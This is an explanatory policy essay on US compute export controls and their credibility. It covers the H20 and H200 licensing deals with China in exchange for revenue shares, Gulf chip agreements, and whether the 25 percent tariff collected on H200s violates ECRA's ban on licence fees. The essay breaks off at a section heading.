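# Negotiated Chip Licences, Revenue Sharing and the Credibility of Compute Controls

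## What are compute controls, and whom must they convince?

Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy or use the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems. The most consequential are US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Since October 2022 these rules have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. Since August 2025 the US government has also agreed to license some restricted chips for sale there in return for a share of the proceeds. The share was 15 percent for the H20, which the American chip designer Nvidia had built to fit the limits for China, and later 25 percent for Nvidia's much more powerful H200. Other buyers have negotiated access case by case. Critics argue that these deals make the controls less credible. To judge that claim, we need to know what the controls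 do and which of their effects depend on people believing in the controls.

### Chips as a point of control

"Compute" means computing power, and compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data, for four reasons. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from a particular buyer because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or data set can pass it on and still have it. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Finally, a handful of firms dominate the hardest steps of production, so a government with influence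 over them has influence over nearly everyone who wants an advanced chip. One of these firms is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

According to Sastry and colleagues, governments could use this influence to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial systems and enforce prohibitions on reckless ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would use limits inside chips, backed by registries and export controls, to make training above a set scale technically infeasible as well as illegal. US export controls have a narrower purpose. BIS justifies them chiefly by the need to keep China from using American technology to modernise its armed forces.

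The leverage may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better algorithms could reduce the compute a dangerous system needs, and that other countries might build their own chip industries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that production may be less concentrated by the time chips with built-in governance functions, such as metering their own use, are widespread. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. For now, a government that wants to control compute has to rely on export licences, which are an older instrument.

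### How a US chip control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS controls dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, may require a licence to export them, and alone investigates breaches and enforces the Act. The licence requirement can also apply when an item is re-exported from one foreign country to another or transferred within a foreign country.

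Performance decides which chips go on the list. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the top tier in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls into the top tier if its performance is high enough for its area. Without this second test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to equal a few large ones. A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips, which exporters could ship to China under a licence exception after notifying BIS. An administration official quoted in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily said that the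 two measures set "a bright line restriction".

A listing requires the exporter to apply for a licence, rather than banning the export outright. The decision then depends on the review policy in the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption of refusal. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. It set a presumption of approval for the other destinations on its list.

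BIS can therefore loosen a control substantially without removing any chip from the list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to certain conditions. That ceiling is more than four times the 2023 threshold. BIS called the new policy "discretionary", and ECRA allowed it to make the change without first inviting public comment.

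BIS can also act faster and less publicly by sending a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a product needs a licence. The requirement then binds that company without any published rule. Nvidia and its rival AMD received such notices about exports to China in late August 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Officials have also used a notice to apply a published rule early. The October 2023 limits were due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

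The April 2025 notice restricted a chip that the published thresholds had not covered. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a US securities filing that the government had told it on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia's results for the quarter included a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

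By then, three general rules had built up the system. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put advanced chips on the control list, required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and extended its reach to more foreign-made chips. That rule also wrote recent "is informed" letters into general regulation, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). The October 2023 rule changed the thresholds because chips just under the old ones were nearly as good for training. It also covered more countries to hinder diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country for which they have no licence. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system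 with tiers of countries. It also added a control on some AI models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

Industry and US allies protested against the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

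### Deny, deter, signal, assure

Credibility is how likely an audience thinks a government is to carry out a stated rule, threat or promise. A control can serve four purposes, and only one of them, denial, can work without credibility. If BIS refuses to license a sale of H200s to a laboratory and the chips are not shipped, the laboratory cannot train a model on them, even if its directors were sure that BIS would give way.

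Deterrence works on people who could get the chips but decide not to. A dealer considering relabelling a shipment of servers weighs the mark-up against the penalty and their own estimate of the chance of getting caught. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked breaking US export law, with penalties up to imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. On the same day, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reported that the agency had promised to tell its enforcement officers not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. There may have been good reasons for both, but a warning restrains only those who expect the agency to act on it, and BIS had just shown that it does not enforce every rule it has published.

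A control is also a signal. By giving up sales, the sender (the state that imposes the control) shows the target state and its own allies how much it will pay to keep the chips out of the target's hands. A speech, which costs nothing, would show much less. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was a cost of this kind, though the company's shareholders bore it rather than the Treasury. Once the government takes a percentage of the sales, it earns money from the exports it had restricted, and observers must reassess how much the restriction was worth to it.

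Assurance is the promise that those who comply will get their chips. In October 2024 BIS opened a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that exporters could supply them without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator's government had to vouch for the security of the technology. In return, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, the scheme would "facilitate quick and reliable" exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Diffusion Rule made a similar offer on a larger scale, offering access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. A data-centre operator pays for guards, audits and customer checks before the chips arrive, so an operator who doubts the promise will spend less on security or look for another supplier.

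In practice, denial depends partly on belief, because American officials can do only part of it themselves. Ansari observes that export controls presuppose that somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls don't provide these abilities. A refusal at the point of manufacture is close to a physical barrier, because a few firms make almost all the chips. Once the chips are in a third country, keeping them from China depends on dealers, data-centre operators and foreign customs services, who have to decide that obeying is worth their while.

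### Four audiences

The target state, here China, decides how much to spend on its own chip industry and whether to bargain, retaliate or wait. Beijing has more reason to build substitutes if it believes a ban is permanent, and more reason to press for the next concession if it believes the ban is negotiable. An American official who wants to slow Chinese chipmaking might therefore want Beijing to believe something different from what an official seeking Chinese restraint in a trade dispute would want it to believe.

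Allies matter because some of them are home to firms that the controls must cover to prevent leaks, and those firms lose sales when their governments follow Washington's lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to persuade governments whose territory smugglers might use. Its rule of November 2026 adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a heightened risk of diversion. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The effect of that threat depends on whether those governments expect it to be used against them.

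When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when the stated policy does not presume refusal. This forecast was made for a paperwork calculation, so it is weak evidence of what exporters did, but it shows that the agency expects a change in stated policy to alter behaviour before anyone has received a licence. Exporters also have to guess which rules are in effect. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance while the Diffusion Rule stood unenforced. In May 2026, BIS found it necessary to restate, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that foreign branches of Chinese companies also need a licence, a requirement that had been in force since November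 2023.

Smugglers weigh the risk of prosecution against the profit on each chip. An exception could encourage them by suggesting that Washington cares less about the controls, but it could also discourage them if legal sales undercut their prices.

### Does credibility matter at all?

One argument against granting exceptions is that they weaken even the controls on chips that nobody has licensed. The clearest illustration is a rule that BIS issued on 29 September 2025, which extended its licence requirements for blacklisted companies to any firm that those companies own by half or more. On 10 November BIS suspended the rule for a year because Washington had promised to do so in a trade deal with China, International Trade Insights (2025) reported. If a government will exchange a national-security rule for trade concessions, and a chip limit for a percentage of revenue, each audience can reasonably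 infer that the remaining rules are negotiable too. Beijing would then hold out for better terms, allies would ask why their own firms should forgo sales that American firms are making, exporters would spend money on lobbying that they might have spent on compliance, and smugglers would expect lighter treatment.

The sceptic replies that credibility is a talking point and that only the number of chips delivered matters. On this view, two policies that put the same computing power into Chinese data centres have the same effect on Chinese AI, however firm each looks in Washington. The sceptic adds that there was not much of a promise to break, because BIS has rewritten these rules repeatedly since 2022 and everyone affected knew it could do so again. The sceptic may still oppose the H200 sales because of the number of chips they deliver.

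The two positions predict different outcomes when a government announces an exception but few chips are delivered. If the sceptic is right, little else should change. If credibility matters, Chinese chip purchases and investment, allied licensing decisions, exporters' compliance or smuggling should change by more than the deliveries can explain.

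## What has Washington allowed, to whom and in return for what?

The H200 licences come close to the case that would distinguish the two positions, in which a large exception exists on paper but few chips are delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. It marked these approvals "Approved, not shipped" in a summary dated 11 May. Figures in the public debate may count the chips that exporters asked to sell, the chips that BIS approved or the chips that reached a buyer, and these totals differ by very large factors.

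| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required to sell the H20 to China | None; Nvidia bears the loss |
| May 2025 | Framework agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Investment in the US, security commitments |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 for China | Linked by officials to trade talks |
| August 2025 | Licences for the H20 and AMD's MI308 | 15 percent of revenue |
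| November 2025 | Approvals for state-backed firms in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting conditions |
| December 2025 | Announcement that China may buy the H200 | 25 percent of sales |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Certifications, testing in the US, a cap on volume |

### The H20: four months from ban to licence

Nvidia first warned investors that the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 could cost it up to about $5.5 billion. The eventual charge was a billion dollars lower because the company found other uses for some of the materials. The government had set no end date for the requirement, but three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It promised to grant the licences but still required Nvidia to have them.

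The licences came in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's counterpart, the MI308. President Trump told reporters that month that he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

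The deal raised very little because Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying. Nvidia put its H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025 at about $50 million, 15 percent of which is about $7.5 million. The H20 was the same chip in August as in April, when officials feared that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. An observer could conclude that officials had revised their estimate of the risk, or that they had found something they valued more.

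### The H200: the president names a price

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, compared with roughly 2,400 for the H20. The threshold for the top tier of controlled chips is 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained off limits.

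Exporters acted before the regulations changed. On 19 December Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The presumption of denial remained in the regulations for almost four more weeks, so Nvidia evidently treated the president's post as the policy.

A year later, on 1 December 2026, Huang described to members of two House committees how the percentage was set. "President Trump started at 50 percent," he said in the published transcript, which Cameron quotes. Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15. Trump decided on 25, and Huang accepted. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia would have found it very hard to make a profit at 50 percent. He added that Nvidia had never before paid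 the US government a fee or a share of its revenue, and agreed that the demand was unusual.

This is one party's recollection, from a witness who repeatedly told the lawmakers that he could not recall key details. But it fits Trump's account of the H20 deal, in which the two men also haggled over a percentage. Huang's counter-offer of 15 percent was the rate Nvidia was already paying on the H20, so the first exception seems to have set a reference price for the second, and the second may do the same for a third. When the lawmakers asked about a hypothetical sale of Blackwell chips on the same terms, Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25 percent fee.

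In the exchange that Cameron quotes, no one connects any of the percentages to an estimate of what China could do with the chips. Critics focused on that omission. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". Huang called access to China "a big gift" to Nvidia and an opportunity for American industry. He estimated that the market the company had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year.

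### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, the rule limits a chip's total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write its working memory, to 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X comes in just under the TPP ceiling. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips at or below the H200 and the MI325X, and as essentially codifying what the administration had already announced on social media. BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit two products that the government had decided to allow.

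An exporter that wants case-by-case review must meet several kinds of conditions. To protect American buyers, it must certify that there is enough of the product in the United States, that the sale will not delay any American customer, and that it will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. The combined TPP of the exports to China and Macau must also be less than half the combined TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

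The cap is a ratio, so it rises with American sales, regardless of how Chinese buyers plan to use the chips. An exporter that has shipped a million H200s to American users could send just under 500,000 to China. Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 H200s have been approved for Chinese buyers. If the ratio counts only H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million to American users before it could deliver them all. The cap protects the American lead in H200s, but it has little to do with how much computing power would be dangerous in Chinese data centres.

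Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access to the chips, and name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It must also describe the site's physical security and submit the customer's procedures for screening its users. If the customer rents out AI services, the exporter must verify a commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosure. Mayer Brown expected BIS to keep refusing most sales linked to military, intelligence or surveillance work.

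Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the country for testing, which lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are H200s, but not who will use them in China a year later. For that, BIS relies largely on documents supplied by the seller, which has a financial interest in the export.

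Accounts differ on how closely officials examined those papers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia's spokesman said the review took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes, and BIS said that several agencies took part. These accounts are compatible, since Kessler could have pressed for speed during a long review.

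### Who got licences

ECRA normally keeps licence applications confidential, but it lets Congress publish them when secrecy would harm the national interest. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that power on 19 November 2026. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 across 21 applications, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

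EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down part of the total by buyer and supplier. The four AMD entries add up to 300,000 chips. The other 579,868 match Cameron's figure for the H200, so the remaining row below can be worked out by subtraction.

| Buyer (with subsidiaries) | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
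| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | about 308,000 | 0 | about 308,000 |
| All | about 580,000 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that it was probably BIS's limit on what each customer could buy from each supplier. If so, a company could double its allowance by buying from both Nvidia and AMD, as Tencent and ByteDance did through subsidiaries.

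BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that exporters requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who took this as a sign of restraint: "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything". The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because exporters that expect cuts have reason to inflate their requests, and some of the other 2.6 million chips may have been in applications that BIS had not yet decided. In a single application, Nvidia asked for 445,000 H200s for Tencent, about six times the number BIS approved for that buyer. Nobody can tell whether that cut was severe without knowing how many Tencent would have bought.

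The committee pointed out that four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they received 272,000 of the approvals, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

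McGuire's figure counts approved chips, most of which had not been shipped. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. That was four weeks after the date of the BIS summary. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so at the time of approval the listed companies' share was Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17 percent. The list does not forbid selling chips to these companies. Its direct effect is to bar them from US defence contracts, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD to Chinese military* (2026).

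That answers the charge that BIS ignored the list in all four cases, though it is a weak defence in Tencent's case. Within about six months, the Commerce Department cleared three companies to buy some of the best chips on the market and the Pentagon named the same companies as supporters of the Chinese military. BIS did not have to treat a Pentagon listing as decisive, but a foreign government would reasonably ask which department's decision reflected US policy.

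The committee also raised concerns about two intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. Mast called them suspected "smuggling fronts", and the New York Times had found their offices empty. The committee said that all the Nvidia and AMD applications nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as low. Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to these firms, but the applications show only that Nvidia proposed to use them.

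### What was shipped

In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200s licensed for China. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His estimate of "very few" covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

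By then the obstacle was Beijing's own import restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of the chips Washington had allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia reported on 26 August that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. Its total revenue was $96.2 billion, so those sales came to less than $1 billion. The company also wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock.

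Nvidia's sales to China of licensed products from the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, after which they stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sum was only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but it was large by the standards of a Chinese AI company. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, it would buy nearly 90,000 H200s, around 15 percent of the number that BIS had approved by May. If the US government took a quarter of the full amount, it received $600 million.

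These figures are hard to reconcile with a Reuters report in November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had sold all of them for $2.4 billion, it would have charged $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of any plausible price. So either most of that stock was not part of the sales that Nvidia reported, or the estimate is too high. Stored chips could reach the mainland quickly if Beijing changed its mind, without any new decision in Washington. Far fewer had already arrived, with several large internet companies obtaining about 10,000 H200s each, according to the same report.

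The H200 licences are also a poor measure of Nvidia's total sales to Chinese customers. Buyers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of its revenue that quarter, Inquisitr reported, which is about $11 billion. Licensed H200s made up less than a quarter of that. The rest is not evidence of evasion, because Nvidia sells many products that need no licence.

### The Gulf agreements

Washington also negotiated with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which, unlike China, are American partners. The main worry about selling to them is that chips or computing power could pass to China. Both Gulf states wanted far more chips than the Biden administration had been ready to approve.

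In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the region, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, would develop it. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones to prevent diversion. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

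Saudi Arabia's agreement was looser. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The GB300 is a Blackwell product more powerful than anything on offer to China. The kingdom pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States.

Licences followed slowly. In September 2025 Microsoft received permission to ship GB300s to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, so the number of GB300s was much smaller. Bloomberg reported in October that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for the UAE after the Emiratis made firm plans for matching investment. That round did not include G42. In November the department cleared G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met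 security and reporting requirements. For G42 that was about a third of the yearly allocation Reuters had reported in May.

The staged approvals resemble a well-designed bargain in some ways, because officials approved American cloud companies, which already answer to US law, before state-backed buyers. But the October timing also suggests that officials used licences to extract investment, and matching investment does nothing to stop chips from being diverted to China.

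Critics also cite business ties. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial. The families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, have stakes in World Liberty. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. The investment became public about two weeks before the chip agreement. The Times said it found no evidence that either deal was explicitly offered in return for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million shortly before Trump's inauguration.

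The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty denied that its deal had anything to do with chips. No public evidence contradicts them. Still, a government deciding whether to match American controls can see who received a licence and what else passed between the parties, but not why the licence was granted.

### The reasons officials gave

To predict the next licence, an exporter or a foreign ministry needs to know why Washington granted the last one. A security judgement should hold until the technology or the threat changes, and a trade concession should hold until the other side breaks the deal. If Washington granted the licence for revenue, anyone who can pay the price can get one.

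The April 2025 halt is the only one of these decisions on China that officials explained on security grounds alone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations for the July reversal in the same week. He said that the H20 was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology if they could buy a chip well short of the best. Under the first explanation, the sale was a concession, while the second would make it good policy whatever China did about magnets. Neither explanation requires the 15 percent revenue share that followed in August.

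In announcing the H200 decision, Trump said he had told Xi about it, promised to protect national security and named the government's cut. Huang recalled that the president had seen the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Kessler explained BIS's January rule change by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If that is the real reason, Blackwell chips should become exportable once a later generation has surpassed them. If the money was decisive, Chinese buyers could get them as soon as the two presidents and Nvidia agreed on a figure.

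Even the 25 percent has been described in different ways. Trump called it a share of sales, the proclamation used to collect it treats it as a tariff imposed for national security, and Huang told Congress it was a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology". In the Gulf, officials spoke of investment, partnership and keeping the region's data centres on American chips instead of Huawei's. These aims conflict less, although an ally that has offered no investment might wonder how it will be treated.

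Governments rarely act on a single motive, and their motives are hard for outsiders to judge because the officials who speak for the controls may not be the ones who decide them. When BIS restricted chips for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies in November 2026, it said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the White House National Security Council.

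## How is the 25 percent collected, and is it lawful?

The government collects its share of H200 sales as a tariff on chips that enter the United States only for the testing that BIS requires. A court would have to decide whether a charge on such chips is really an import duty or a fee for permission to export.

### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

Nvidia could send H20s to China directly from the factory in Taiwan, but an H200 for a Chinese buyer must first go to an American laboratory for testing. Its entry into the United States triggers the 25 percent tariff. President Trump imposed this tariff on 14 January 2026 through Proclamation 11,002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The chip can leave for China once it has passed the test and the exporter holds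 a BIS licence. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the same route and concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which includes AMD's MI325X. BIS's licensing rule sets maximum performance limits but no minimum, so a weaker chip such as the H20 can get the same case-by-case review without owing the tariff.

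Importers owe no tariff on chips for American data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary may exempt other uses. The proclamation defines a US data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so a company that installs H200s in a smaller building, and is neither a start-up nor doing research, appears to owe the tariff unless the Secretary exempts it. White & Case noted that the filing instructions don't specify what proof of use an importer must offer.

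Under American customs law, the government ordinarily refunds most of the duty on goods that are later exported, which is called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for these chips. Otherwise exporters could have reclaimed nearly all of the duty, and the government would have earned almost nothing from the sales to China.

Suppose an H200 sells for $27,000 and the importer declares the same value to customs. The duty is $6,750. If Nvidia absorbs it, Nvidia keeps $20,250 before costs; if Nvidia adds it to the price, the buyer pays $33,750. But customs officers tax the declared value of the import, which may differ from the price in China. At a declared value of $20,000, the duty would be $5,000, or 18.5 percent of the $27,000 sale price. The tariff also applies to equipment containing a listed chip. If a server contained eight H200s and $84,000 of other parts, its value would be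 $300,000 and the duty would be $75,000, which is $21,000 more than on the chips alone. There appears to be no public total of what the tariff has raised.

### The 15 percent that Nvidia did not pay

The 2025 arrangement for the H20 had no such mechanism. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected 15 percent of the revenue and that Nvidia had refused to pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Nvidia shipped a small number of H20s and paid no share on them, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). So when Huang offered 15 percent for the H200, Nvidia had never paid that rate. Teter was speaking for Nvidia, and his testimony does not show whether AMD paid anything on the MI308.

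This matters for credibility however the courts rule on the tariff. Nvidia was willing to act on a presidential announcement that opened a market, but it wanted a law before it would pay. It shipped without meeting the condition the president had announced. In December 2025 it applied to sell H200s on the basis of another presidential announcement, weeks before the regulations changed.

Representative Gregory Meeks said that Teter had considered the H20 share illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Meeks is a critic of the sales, but the transcript supports part of this account. Teter gave both ECRA and the Constitution as reasons for refusing to pay. He also said that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from H200 sales, as Evans (2026) noted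 in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*. That testimony would be useful to a judge deciding what the tariff was for.

### Is the tariff a licence fee?

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that the tariff is such a fee. The government agreed to license the H200 in return for money, made exporters bring the chips through the United States, and then taxed almost nothing else. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), she concludes that collecting the charge through customs instead of BIS changes only its form.

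The best reply is that the law's exact wording bans fees for handling applications, and BIS charges nothing for that. By May 2026 it had approved almost 880,000 chips that had not shipped, and exporters owe the tariff only if they bring their chips into the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) suggests two further points for the defence. The tariff might catch some chips meant for American use, and it would miss any chip made in the United States and sold to China. The 100-megawatt definition lends some support to the first point.

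No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban. Its phrase "in connection with" is broad, and the ban would achieve little if the government could avoid it by charging the same exporter under another statute. But a challenger would have to overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review, which shield BIS from suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency. Courts can still intervene when an agency plainly breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition, and Dong thinks the fee ban is such a prohibition. A plain violation is hard to show, though, when the president imposed the charge under a different law and customs officers collect it, so the ECRA objection is weaker in court than the wording of the ban suggests.

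### Does the tariff "adjust the imports"?

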